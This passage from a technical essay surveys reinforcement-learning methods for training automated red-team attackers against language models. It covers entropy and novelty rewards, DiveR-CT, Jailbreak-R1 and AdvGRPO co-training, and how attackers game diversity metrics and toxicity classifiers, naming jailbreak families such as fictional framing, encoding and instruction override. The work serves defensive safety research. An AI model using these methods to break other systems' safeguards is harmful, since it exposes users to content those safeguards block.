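| Starting state | The prompt | Yes |
| Action | The next token | No |
| Dynamics | The chosen token joins the text | No |
| Reward | The judge's score for the answer | No |

The theorems allow the dynamics and the reward to change but hold the distribution of starting states fixed, and an unseen jailbreak family changes that distribution. The puck policy had learned several routes to a goal, and one of them was still open. A defender that answers an encoded question usually had many refusals available but didn't treat the question as one it should refuse, so learning more ways to refuse doesn't fix this failure.

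Adding an empty state before the prompt, so that the prompt's arrival counts as dynamics, doesn't usefully extend the second theorem to new prompts either. The distance between the training and test dynamics is infinite if something that happened in training can't happen in the test, and a test with only encoded prompts excludes every training prompt. A test that mixes old and new prompts can fall within the permitted range, but the old prompts alone can then satisfy the guarantee, even if the defender fails on every new one.

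Eysenbach and Levine distinguish their problem from that of learning policies that transfer to new environments. An earlier theorem, in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), shows that for any collection of reward functions, there is some reward on which maximum-entropy training gives the robust policy, meaning the one with the best worst case across the collection. But the proof constructs that reward from the logarithm of the robust policy's own probabilities, so a developer would need the robust policy before starting. The theorem also covers only changes in reward, not changes in prompts.

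### Variety of strategy and variety of wording

The remaining argument for an entropy bonus is that it makes the attacker try more strategies, which gives the defender better training data. Here the difficulty is what the bonus measures. Suppose every attack prompt $X$ uses exactly one strategy $S$, with a combination counting as a strategy of its own. The chain rule for entropy gives

$$H(X)+H(S\mid X)=H(S)+H(X\mid S).$$

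Since the text settles the strategy, $H(S\mid X)$ is zero, which leaves

$$H(X)=H(S)+H(X\mid S).$$

The entropy of the text is the entropy of the strategy plus the entropy of the wording once the strategy is fixed. An attacker that uses four strategies equally, with eight equally likely wordings for each, has 2 + 3 = 5 bits of entropy. An attacker that only does role play, with 32 equally likely wordings, has 0 + 5 = 5 bits. Both get the same bonus, and the role-play attacker would get a larger one by learning a few more wordings.

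The bonus can even favour a less successful strategy. If strategy $s$ has $n_s$ wordings that all earn the same reward $r_s$, its share under the best policy is proportional to $n_s e^{r_s/\alpha}$. For example, suppose an attacker's encoded prompts succeed 60% of the time and its role plays succeed 50%. With $\alpha$ at 0.05 and one wording each, encoding gets 88% of the prompts. But role plays can be worded much more freely. If there are a thousand wordings for role plays and ten for encoded prompts, role play gets 93%, because most of the available entropy comes from its wordings.

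Averaging token entropy over the whole response, as *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) does, makes this worse. Suppose a 100-token prompt has 1 bit of entropy per token from wording and 2 bits in total from the choice among four strategies. If the attacker drops three of the strategies, the average falls only from 1.02 to 1.00 bits per token, which someone monitoring it would probably mistake for noise.

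A strong bonus on tokens also damages the text. Suppose only one token makes sense at some point in a prompt and earns a reward of 1, while the other 99,999 in the vocabulary earn nothing. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the best policy picks the sensible token only 18% of the time, because the others are so numerous. The same coefficient would have given the attacker with three strategies a reasonable mix of 73%, 27% and 0.5%. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) argues that the bias from a conventional entropy bonus is generally worse for language models than for games and control tasks, where a policy has at most hundreds of actions.

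Yin and colleagues expect the same failure in attackers. While successes are rare, the reward gives little guidance, so the entropy term dominates and the prompts become incoherent. They therefore apply their bonus only when entropy falls below a cap, for example 0.5. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) calls the general problem entropy explosion and argues that training has to keep entropy within a range, since too much randomness obscures the learning signal. A cap can keep the text readable, but the bonus still acts on tokens and doesn't favour varied strategies over varied wordings.

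An alternative is to compute entropy over strategies directly. This requires a labeller to assign each prompt a strategy, and one with a fixed list will miss any strategy that isn't on it. Researchers have started to separate the two kinds of entropy in other settings. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) measures entropy over meanings as well as tokens, but it uses entropy over meanings to order training questions by difficulty, not to reward the model.

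### Entropy added to the advantage

Some methods described as entropy-guided don't maximise entropy at all. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, noticed that models solving mathematics problems are less certain at words such as "however", which set the direction of the argument, and at sentences in which they check their own work. To encourage such behaviour they add a term to the advantage $A_t$ of each token:

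$$A_t^{\text{shaped}}=A_t+\min\!\left(\alpha H_t^{\text{detach}},\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\right).$$

$H_t$ is the model's entropy when it chose the token. (This formula follows their code, while the one in their text also divides the first term by $\kappa$.) They set $\kappa$ to 2, so the addition is never more than half the size of the original advantage and can't turn a punishment into a reward. "Detached" means that the training software treats the entropy as a fixed number and doesn't compute a gradient to increase it. A true entropy bonus does have this gradient, which pushes probabilities closer together.

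Earlier, the bookshop's defender gave one refusal, with an advantage of 1.73, and three bad answers, with −0.58 each. Cheng and colleagues use an $\alpha$ of 0.4 with GRPO. If the defender's entropy was 2 nats when it chose a token in the refusal, that token's advantage rises to 2.53. If the entropy was 0.05 nats, the advantage rises only to 1.75. An uncertain token in one of the bad answers goes from −0.58 to −0.29, so the update penalises it half as much.

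The larger push in good answers makes the model more certain. Suppose a model has four equally likely ways to continue, which is 2 bits of entropy, and samples one that leads to a good answer. An ordinary update might raise that continuation's probability to 40% and split the rest evenly, leaving 1.92 bits. A stronger update that raises it to 50% leaves 1.79 bits. By reinforcing choices the model made while unsure, the term therefore tends to remove that uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues make the same point, and describe the effect as a way of stopping the term from encouraging exploration for too long.

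Their measurements agree with this. After 2,000 training steps, entropy was 0.17 with the added term and 0.34 without it. Both runs used a looser upper clipping limit, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. Without the looser limit, entropy fell to 0.03. Loosening the limit therefore raised entropy more than the added term lowered it. A true entropy bonus kept entropy higher, but entropy spiked after step 1,500.

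The added term still seems to have helped. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the model could solve 20 within 256 attempts before reinforcement learning and only 14 after GRPO, a loss one would expect from a narrowing policy. With the added term it solved 17. A second model, specialised in mathematics, solved one fewer problem on the same test with the term than without it. So a model can keep a wider range of solutions than the baseline even when its token entropy is lower. Pu and colleagues took the detached entropy term in EG-GRPO from this work, so a good result for their defender wouldn't on its own show that higher entropy had helped.

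### Reinforcement learning and unseen rules

Pu and colleagues cite *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) for the claim that entropy regularisation helps a policy explore more widely. That paper compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. It doesn't vary or measure entropy, so it can't support the claim.

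Its findings are still relevant to unseen attacks. In one task, a model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Chu and colleagues trained it with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, then tested it with values of 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, the model navigated a city using compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test. Both methods started from the same partly trained model.

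| Accuracy under the unseen rule | Start | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation, per step | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

Reinforcement learning improved performance under rules the model hadn't trained on, while supervised fine-tuning worsened it. Making the supervised examples more varied, by adding attempts that contained mistakes and corrections, still lowered performance on the unseen card rule. But reinforcement learning failed when it started from a model that couldn't yet follow the instructions, and it couldn't restore performance in a model that supervised training had already overfitted. Its gain on the unseen card rule rose from 0.48 points when the model could check and revise its answer once to 5.99 points when it could do so ten times.

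It is not settled why reinforcement learning did better. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for an explanation in the training data and tries to close the gap by filtering the data used by the supervised method. The tests were easier than an unseen jailbreak in one respect, because the prompt always stated the new rule, for example that a king was now worth 13. A jailbreak may explain how to decode a question, but it won't state that the model should refuse to answer.

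## Experiments that reward attackers for variety

The first attackers trained with reinforcement learning had no exploration term. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues trained a language model to write prompts that draw offensive answers from another model, using only a reward for success and a KL penalty. A heavier KL penalty makes such an attacker less repetitive, but Hong and colleagues found that it also makes the prompts less effective, because it keeps the attacker close to a starting model that may be bad at attacking. Later methods reward variety directly, so their designers must decide how to measure variety and how to weigh it against success.

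### Rewarding novelty as well as randomness

Hong and colleagues judged an entropy bonus insufficient on its own, because an attacker can choose at random among a few prompts that it has already used many times. With the weights filled in, their attacker maximises the average of

$$R(y)-0.001\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-0.01\log\pi(x\mid z)+B_{\text{wording}}(x)+B_{\text{meaning}}(x).$$

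The terms are the task reward, the KL penalty, the entropy bonus and the two novelty rewards. A classifier supplies the task reward, which is the probability that the target's answer is toxic. The novelty reward on meaning is

$$B_{\text{meaning}}(x)=-\frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{x'\in\mathcal X}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big),$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the set of earlier prompts and $\phi(x)$ is the prompt's sentence embedding. (Hong and colleagues print a sum, but they say that the term has the same range as $R(y)$, which implies an average.)

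Their attacker was GPT-2, a small model with 137 million parameters. In one task, it added a few words to the opening of a film review to try to make another copy of GPT-2 continue with something toxic. Adding the entropy and novelty terms to the attacker's training left its success rate about the same but made its successful prompts much more varied in wording and meaning. In a second task, the attacker wrote instructions for models trained to follow them. There the extra terms also raised the success rate, presumably because effective prompts were harder to find and exploration mattered more.

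The effect of a novelty reward depends on what it is applied to. Hong and colleagues also trained an attacker with a reward for varied answers from the target. This attacker tended to repeat nearly the same question and collect different answers.

They trained attackers with different combinations of terms to see what each contributed. The entropy bonus alone slightly raised success and the diversity of meaning but left the diversity of wording unchanged, which is a little surprising because varying the wording is the easiest way to earn the bonus. The bonus wasn't negligible. At a weight of 0.01, a 20-token prompt averaging 2 nats per token would earn 0.4, compared with at most 1 for a toxic answer. Within the full objective, raising the entropy bonus's weight from 0.01 to 1 considerably reduced success. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the attacker's choice of words more random,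 increased diversity, but not as much as the novelty rewards did.

Hong and colleagues then attacked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which its developers had trained to avoid toxic answers, and reported 196 successful prompts. That number is doubtful. In one published example, the model's answer is a polite explanation that college football isn't a real activity, and the classifier gives it a 51% probability of being toxic. The other examples in the main text also read as confused rather than toxic. In a pilot study, 16 people tried 100 prompts without getting any answer above 50%, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign of the attacker's strength. But the people were presumably looking for truly toxic answers, while the attacker could learn to elicit any answers the classifier scored as toxic.

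### Balancing variety against success

Adding the terms together means choosing their weights, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the right weight for novelty can depend on the model and the task. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this in *DiveR-CT*, where the curiosity-driven attacker with its default weights lost much of its success against the chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.

Zhao and colleagues' solution is to stop maximising success. They reason that an attack with a harm score of 0.96 is hardly more useful than one with 0.83, especially since the classifier is imperfect. The attacker therefore only has to keep its average harm score above a threshold $d$, and it maximises variety subject to that. Leaving out a second constraint of the same kind, which keeps the prompts readable, the problem is

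$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V(x)+\lambda\,(h(y)-d)\big].$$

Here $h(y)$ is the harm score and $V(x)$ contains the entropy, novelty and KL terms. $\lambda$ changes during training. If the average harm score is below $d$, $\lambda$ rises, giving successful attacks more weight. If the score is above $d$, $\lambda$ falls, and if it reaches zero, the attacker is rewarded only for variety.

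Suppose $V$ contains only entropy and the bookshop's attacker, with its three strategies, must succeed 48% of the time on average. The best mix is then 46% role play, 37% persuasion and 17% encoding, the same mix that an entropy bonus gave with $\alpha$ at 0.5. The constraint therefore sets $\alpha$ in effect, and resets it when the defender changes. But if the defender becomes so strong that no mix reaches the threshold, $\lambda$ keeps rising and the attacker goes back to pursuing success above all.

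Zhao and colleagues also changed the novelty reward for meaning, because it used the average similarity to all earlier prompts, which each new prompt affects less and less. Suppose the attacker has written 1,000 prompts and finds one whose similarity to each of the others is 0.1. Its novelty reward is −0.1. After ten repeats, the average similarity is still only about 0.11, so the attacker loses almost no reward by continuing to repeat it. Zhao and colleagues instead compare each prompt with its 16 nearest neighbours. After ten repeats, ten of those neighbours are copies, and the reward has fallen to about −0.66.

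The table compares the methods at similar success rates, because an attacker can easily produce varied attacks if they don't have to work. The target was a version of GPT-2 trained to follow instructions. The diversity scores cover only successful attacks, and higher scores mean more variety. The Vendi score estimates how many effectively different prompts a set contains.

| Attacker | Success rate | Wording diversity | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score, meaning |
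|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.885 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity-driven, success weight 1.0 | 0.868 | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 0.869 | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity-driven, success weight 0.4 | 0.692 | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 0.686 | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| Curiosity-driven, success weight 0.3 | 0.444 | 0.829 | 0.355 | 0.083 |
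| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.843 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

The largest difference by far is between the attacker trained only on success and all the others. DiveR-CT also beats the curiosity-driven attacker on every measure at each level of success, but its lead in mean embedding distance at the highest level, 0.018, is smaller than the variation between training runs. Most of its gain in variety comes from lowering the success rate from 87% to 69%, and lowering it further to 49% adds little.

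When Zhao and colleagues gave the curiosity-driven attacker the nearest-neighbour reward, its Vendi score rose from 0.083 to 0.102 at a success rate of 48%. DiveR-CT scored 0.128. The nearest-neighbour reward therefore accounts for a little less than half of the gap, and the constraints probably account for most of the rest.

Dropping the push for maximum harm scores also made the attacker less dependent on the classifier it trained against. Zhao and colleagues rescored every attack with a second classifier that the attackers had never trained against. The success of the attacker trained only on success fell sharply, so much of what it had learned was specific to the first classifier. DiveR-CT kept more of its success than the curiosity-driven attacker did. The training classifier also limits what an attacker can discover. When the researchers trained DiveR-CT with Llama Guard 2, which recognises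 more kinds of harm, it found attacks related to cybersecurity that it hadn't found with the original classifier.

Another way to combine the terms is to multiply them. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, trained attackers at OpenAI against GPT-4 Turbo with the reward

$$R=R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{example}}\times R_{\text{diversity}}\times R_{\text{length}}.$$

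The attacker gets a goal and an example attack, then makes several successive attempts. The reward $R_{\text{example}}$ applies only to the first attempt and rises as the attempt gets closer in meaning to the example. Because the examples differ from goal to goal, this keeps the attacker from writing the same prompt for every goal. The reward $R_{\text{diversity}}$ applies to every later attempt and falls as that attempt gets more similar to the closest earlier one.

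When the reward multiplies its terms, a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another. An attempt with 0.9 for success and 0.1 for diversity has the same sum as one with 0.5 for each, but its product is 0.09 instead of 0.25. Beutel and colleagues found that multiplying was the most effective way to keep the attacker from scoring poorly on one objective. But when one factor is close to zero, the others barely affect the reward, so the researchers kept the length term between 0.5 and 1.

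They added the length term, which lowers the reward for long prompts, because the attacker had found that it could easily make its prompts look varied by adding arbitrary text. The term applies only above a minimum length, so a prompt with a few extra words can avoid the penalty. In one harmless published example, the attacker has to make the model name the capital of Australia. Its tenth attempt slightly rewords the first and adds a meaningless phrase at the end.

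Beutel and colleagues also noticed that attacks with very different goals often followed the same pattern, such as a request for a satirical article, so they tried a version of the diversity reward that first removes the directions in each embedding that distinguish one goal from another. What remains should mostly reflect style and tactics. The table gives their results for jailbreaks, averaged over ten attempts per goal and three training runs.

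| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example given | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Success and likeness to example | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Several attempts, overall diversity rewarded | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Several attempts, style diversity rewarded | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

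Each of the two diversity rewards mainly improved the score it targeted. All the trained attackers were less varied than the untrained model, which almost never succeeded. The comparison with curiosity-driven training is rough, partly because the curiosity-driven attacker's success rate varied widely between runs (a spread of 0.42). Beutel and colleagues also compared its prompts only with those from the last ten batches, whereas Hong and colleagues used the whole history.

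Yin and colleagues train an attacker to plant malicious instructions in text that a model reads, using an entropy bonus whose weight depends on how training is going. They argue that prompt injection is poorly suited to a fixed entropy target, which methods for reasoning tasks often use because the model has to keep producing coherent arguments about many kinds of problem. A prompt-injection attacker has no such general abilities to preserve. It needs as much exploration as it can use while successes are rare and should then concentrate on what works, so a fixed target would be too low early on or too high later.

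If $\bar r$ is the share of attempts that currently succeed and $\tau$ a chosen threshold, the weight of the bonus is

$$\beta(\bar r)=\beta_{\text{base}}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\text{base}})\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}\qquad\text{when }\bar r<\tau,$$

and $\beta_{\text{base}}$ otherwise. With $\tau$ at 20%, the weight is at its maximum when nothing succeeds, three quarters of the way up from the base when 5% of attempts succeed, and at the base from 20% onwards. The bonus still switches off whenever entropy exceeds the cap. A second mechanism multiplies the advantage of successful attempts by up to about five when successes are rare.

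They trained the attacker on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset and tested it on 13 datasets against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist planted instructions. A single attempt succeeded 5% of the time with ordinary GRPO, 9% with only the larger advantages, 57% with only the entropy bonus and 87% with both. This is strong evidence that an entropy bonus can help an attacker find a successful attack. It is much weaker evidence about variety, because the main results measure success and token entropy doesn't show how many methods the attacker uses. The design also reduces exploration once attacks succeed. An attacker that ends up with one phrasing that nearly always works would do very well in this test but provide little variety for training a defence.

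### Where the variety comes from

A reward for variety can act only on what the attacker writes, so the starting model and the training data matter a great deal. Beutel and colleagues add variety from outside the attacker by having a language model generate many goals, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. For prompt injection, these tests were the only measure of success. Attackers trained for success and similarity to the example passed them 32% of the time, and rewarding diversity over several attempts raised this to 42%.

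For jailbreaks, Beutel and colleagues averaged the score from the goal's own test with the score from a general moderation classifier, and the attackers mostly learned to satisfy the classifier. The attackers that made several attempts had success rates of 79% and 86% according to the classifier but achieved their assigned goal only 3% of the time. The simpler version, without the diversity reward, achieved its goal 15% of the time. In a separate comparison with one run per setting, the goal-specific tests didn't increase diversity, while the reward for staying close to the example clearly did. The attackers' variety therefore came more from the examples than from pursuing different goals.

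Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, also start from examples. They train a 7-billion-parameter attacker in three stages. In the first, it learns to imitate 2,000 jailbreaks based on the most varied items in an existing collection. The second stage is a warm-up with GRPO that doesn't involve the target model. A classifier checks whether each prompt still asks for the assigned harmful content. If it does, the prompt gets a consistency reward of 1 and a diversity reward between 0 and 1. Otherwise it gets nothing. Without this check, the attacker could earn the diversity reward by writing about anything at all.

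The attacker needs to succeed only in the third stage, where a successful prompt earns 1 plus its diversity reward and a failed one earns nothing. Guo and colleagues begin with a target whose safety training they have weakened, so that the attacker gets some successes to learn from, and then move to stronger versions. When they trained against the unweakened target from the start, the reward didn't rise steadily.

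Guo and colleagues base the diversity reward on rank. They sort the consistent prompts in a group by how different they are from one another, and the most different gets 1. Even in a group of six role plays with only slightly different characters, one gets the full reward. The comparison also covers only the current group, so an attacker can use the same six ideas for every request without losing any of this reward. Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards would penalise that repetition, at least at first.

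On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the attacker averaged a success rate of about 65% across eight target models and a diversity score of 0.975. The best rival, AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of attack strategies, reached 52% and 0.918. Guo and colleagues didn't include curiosity-driven red teaming or DiveR-CT in this comparison, so the results don't show which way of rewarding variety works best.

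The version without the imitation stage had the same diversity rewards, but its average success was 56% and its diversity 0.864, below AutoDAN-Turbo's. Leaving out the warm-up instead made the attacker only slightly less diverse, so the imitated jailbreaks seem to have contributed more to variety than the warm-up did. Guo and colleagues don't report a version with no diversity reward in either stage, so it isn't clear how much the reward added. They found that the training stages overall made the attackers more successful but less diverse, which suggests that the reward slowed the loss of diversity but didn't stop it.

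### How an attacker can game a diversity score

All of these diversity scores compare texts, either by the words they share or by the distance between their embeddings. An attacker can raise either kind of score without using a new method, and training encourages this if the score is part of the attacker's reward.

Overlap in wording is the easiest measure of variety to game. Suppose two prompts ask the bookshop's assistant the same six-word question. They share all five pairs of neighbouring words, so the overlap is 100%. Now add 15 words about gardening to one prompt and 15 about trains to the other. Each prompt contains 20 pairs, but they still share only five, so the overlap falls to 25%. A defender that can handle one of these prompts can probably handle the other. A length penalty doesn't prevent this kind of gaming, because synonyms also reduce the overlap without making the prompt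 longer.

Replacing words with synonyms usually changes a prompt's embedding very little, but changing the topic can change it a lot. If the attacker uses the same role play to ask about a crime novel and then about a gardening manual, the two embeddings may be far apart even though the trick is identical. Removing the directions associated with the goal, as Beutel and colleagues do, should help, but only to the extent that style and goal occupy different directions in the embedding.

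Averaging the distances causes a further problem, because it can give an attacker with one method a higher score than an attacker with ten. Suppose the first attacker alternates between those two role plays, and the distance between them is 1. Two of its prompts picked at random differ half the time, so the mean distance is 0.5. The second attacker uses ten different methods equally often, with a distance of 0.5 between any two. Its prompts differ 90% of the time, so the mean distance is 0.45.

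The Vendi score handles this case better. It takes the matrix of similarities between all the prompts, divides it by the number of prompts, computes the entropy of the eigenvalues and takes the exponential of that entropy. The attacker with two repeated prompts scores 2 and the one with ten methods scores about 5.3. The score still relies on the embeddings, so topic can distort it too.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments illustrate the problem with averages. When they rewarded the attacker for distance from the whole history instead of the nearest neighbours, the rewarded measure, mean embedding distance, rose from 0.391 to 0.411, but all three of their other diversity scores fell. Beutel and colleagues read the curiosity-driven attacker's prompts and found them fairly uniform despite their high diversity scores. A high score is therefore more convincing when it comes from a measure that the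 attacker wasn't trained on, and when someone has read a sample of the prompts.

Counting strategies comes closer to what a defender's developers want to know, but it needs a labeller and usually a list of strategies. Rainbow Teaming, for example, sorts attacks into an archive by features that experts chose in advance. A count is also easy to inflate. The bookshop's attacker could write every prompt as a role play, put one harmless word into shifted letters and mention a deadline, and the labeller might credit it with role play, encoding and persuasion. If combinations count separately, ten labels give 1,023 possible strategies, many of them with no practical difference. A count also ignores how often each strategy is used. An attacker that uses role play 97% of the time and three other methods 1% each has four strategies, but its entropy is 0.24 bits, equivalent to using about 1.2 strategies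 equally often.

None of these scores measures whether two attacks exploit different weaknesses. Training a defender on the first attack and testing it on the second could be one way to find out, but this would take much more compute than comparing texts.

### From varied attacks to a trained defender

These experiments show that researchers can make attackers more varied while keeping much of their success. The added variety may not make a defender more robust, since the attacks may all come from families it would have met anyway.

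Zhao and colleagues also trained defenders, one for each of three attackers. They paired each of the attacker's successful prompts with one of 50 stock refusals, mixed in twice as many ordinary instructions, and fine-tuned the small GPT-2 model that the attackers had been attacking. On three sets of harmful prompts from other researchers, the defender trained on DiveR-CT's attacks was the most robust, followed by those trained on attacks from the curiosity-driven attacker and the success-only attacker, in that order. DiveR-CT and the curiosity-driven attacker had almost the same success rate, about 69%, so the greater variety of DiveR-CT's prompts is a plausible explanation for the difference between their defenders.

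The result is encouraging, but the test is limited. The defender was tiny and had little prior safety training, so training it on almost any set of refusals might have helped. Zhao and colleagues didn't hold out particular attack families, which makes it hard to tell how unfamiliar the test prompts were. They found little or no loss on general benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, but these benchmarks don't measure over-refusal, which training on stock refusals could well have increased.

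## Measurements of attackers narrowing during training

Zhao and colleagues trained each defender after its attacker had finished learning. In co-training, the attacker and defender learn during the same run, so if the attacker settles on one method, the defender has little else to practise on. In three studies from 2026, Microsoft researchers observed attackers narrowing in this way and tested some possible causes and fixes.

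### AdvGRPO and its narrow attacks

AdvGRPO, the co-training method from Bullwinkel and colleagues, alternates between training the attacker and the defender every ten steps. The attacker receives an attack reward for drawing a harmful answer. It also receives a prompt reward, with half the weight, for keeping to the harmful objective, following the strategy in its instructions and writing fluent text. Attackers that write out their reasoning first also receive a third reward.

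They normalise each reward channel separately before adding them, as *GDPO* (2026) proposes. Suppose the bookshop's attacker writes four prompts with attack rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 and prompt rewards of 0.6, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Adding the weighted rewards and then normalising the sum gives advantages of 1.05, −0.95, 0.95 and −1.05, so the two successful prompts get almost the same push, although the first is better written. Normalising each channel first gives 1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and −1.34, so the better-written of the two gets about three times the push.

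The attacker also trains alone for 200 steps before co-training begins. When both models started from scratch, the defender dominated because refusing weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones, and GRPO had few groups with mixed outcomes to learn from.

None of these rewards depends on whether an attack differs from the others, and the attacks converged on a few framings. To study this, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker for 200 steps against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then had it write eight attacks for each test objective. It almost always presented the request as material for a thriller or crime novel. GPT-4.1 stayed fixed throughout, so an attacker can narrow without co-training. An attacker trained before co-training begins may already be narrow by then.

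Bullwinkel and colleagues stop training the defender once the attack reward levels off, because further training risks overfitting the defender to the attacker's few strategies. They suggest that the narrow range of attacks may explain why their defender still performed poorly against some unfamiliar jailbreaks.

### Two attempts to restore variety

They first tried the adaptive entropy bonus from Yin and colleagues, which is strongest when the attacker's rewards are low and switches off when entropy exceeds a cap. They applied it only to the first five tokens of each attack, reasoning that the opening determines the strategy. The bonus was hard to tune. With a maximum weight of 0.1, entropy stayed moderate. At 0.15, the bonus outweighed the reward, entropy rose sharply and the attacks became incoherent.

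The other repair was on-policy entropy flow optimisation (OPEFO), from *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*. It adds no bonus. For each token in a batch, it estimates whether the coming update will raise or lower the model's entropy. If the estimated rises add up to $P$ and the falls to $N$, it multiplies the entropy-raising updates by $1+\lambda$ and the entropy-lowering ones by $1-\lambda$, where

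$$\lambda=\frac{N-P}{N+P}.$$

If the rises total 2 and the falls total 3, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and both totals become 2.4. The method was designed for models learning mathematics. In that setting, entropy under ordinary GRPO started at about 0.25 nats, dropped sharply within 50 steps and was soon close to zero.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared three attackers that differed only in the repair. In the table, Self-BLEU measures how much the attacks overlap in wording, so lower values mean more variety.

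| | No repair | Entropy bonus (0.1) | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy, nats | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The entropy bonus made the attacks slightly more varied but lowered their success rate by about ten points. The attacker now wrote about documentaries, screenplays, training courses and consultancy work as well as novels. Bullwinkel and colleagues count all of these as the same trick, a harmless fictional or professional pretext. This grouping is a judgement about how finely to divide strategies, and they didn't test whether a defender that had learned to resist one pretext would also resist the others.

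OPEFO held token entropy steady, but the attacker kept writing thrillers. The size of $\lambda$ stayed at or below about 0.12, which means that the rises and falls differed by at most about 27% before any correction, so OPEFO had little to correct. Even without a correction, the attacker's final entropy was 1.02 nats, equivalent to choosing among nearly three equally likely tokens at every step. Its wording could still vary plenty while it repeated the same kind of attack.

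Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the narrowing comes from the reward, which favours whichever framing works reliably.

### A measure of lost variety

The table has no column for the attacker before training, so it doesn't show how much variety training removed. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this directly. The attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, once before training and again after every update. For each request $b$, $d_b(u)$ is the mean embedding distance between all pairs of valid attacks after update $u$. Attack diversity retention, or ADR, is

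$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

If the attacks for a typical request were 0.22 apart before training and are 0.14 apart now, ADR is about 0.64. ADR compares only attacks for the same request, so an attacker can't raise it by changing the topic, as it could with many of the diversity scores in the earlier experiments. But an attacker that used the same eight tricks for every request could still have an ADR of 1.

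Tava's set-up differs from AdvGRPO's in several ways. The attacker has no head start, and its instructions don't suggest a strategy. Its reward is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, as judged by a single classifier. Its KL penalty has a weight of 0.005, compared with 0.1 in AdvGRPO, which leaves it freer to move away from its starting model. After every two attacker updates, the defender, a small model called Phi-4-mini, trains with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely. Here the preferred answer is a refusal, and the other is the harmful answer that an attack had drawn.

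Before training, Tava set a criterion for calling an attacker narrower. The attacker's ADR and its entire 95% interval had to be below 0.75, a conventional threshold that corresponds to losing a quarter of the original spread. To rule out attackers that were narrow only because training had broken them, Tava also required nearly all of an attacker's attacks to be valid and its first-attempt success rate to rise by at least ten points.

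After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, ADR was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs, and all three met the criterion. None had met it at the two earlier checks, after 8 and 16 attacker updates. First-attempt success against the original defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. The narrowing wasn't steady. In two runs the attacks became more varied during the first two updates, with ADR reaching 1.41 and 1.66, and in one run it rose from 0.66 to 0.83 before falling again.

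These fluctuations matter because Tava chose when to stop after looking at the data. Tava decided to end training after update 22, when the intervals in all three runs were below 0.75, partly because of the budget. Stopping at a favourable moment can make a result look stronger than it is. However, Tava drew fresh attacks for the final check after making the decision, and they gave nearly the same values. A fourth co-trained run in the follow-up study ended lower still, so a lucky stopping point probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

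Longer attacks also explain some of the narrowing. Attacks were 1.2 to 2.1 times as long at the end of training as at the start, and longer texts tend to have embeddings that are closer together. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final values rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, and their intervals all extended above 0.75. The intervals stayed below 1, so some narrowing remains, but the result meets the preset threshold only if length is ignored.

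Tava also sorted successful attacks into seven families by matching each attack to the closest of seven short descriptions. Across the three runs, hypothetical or fictional framing grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. AdvGRPO's attacker had also favoured fiction, but its instructions contained a strategy and its reward encouraged it to follow that strategy, whereas Tava's attacker had no such instructions or reward.

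The runs ended with similar ADR but very different mixes of attack families. Two of them had an ADR of 0.63. In one, 79% of successful attacks used hypothetical framing. In the other, 32% did, while 30% used invented backstories, 19% changed the format and 17% tried to override instructions. A defender would probably learn more from the second attacker. The family labels are rough, because they come from the same encoder as ADR and each attack gets only one label. But they suggest that attacks can become more alike within families, as well as because fewer families remain.

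### What the defender contributes

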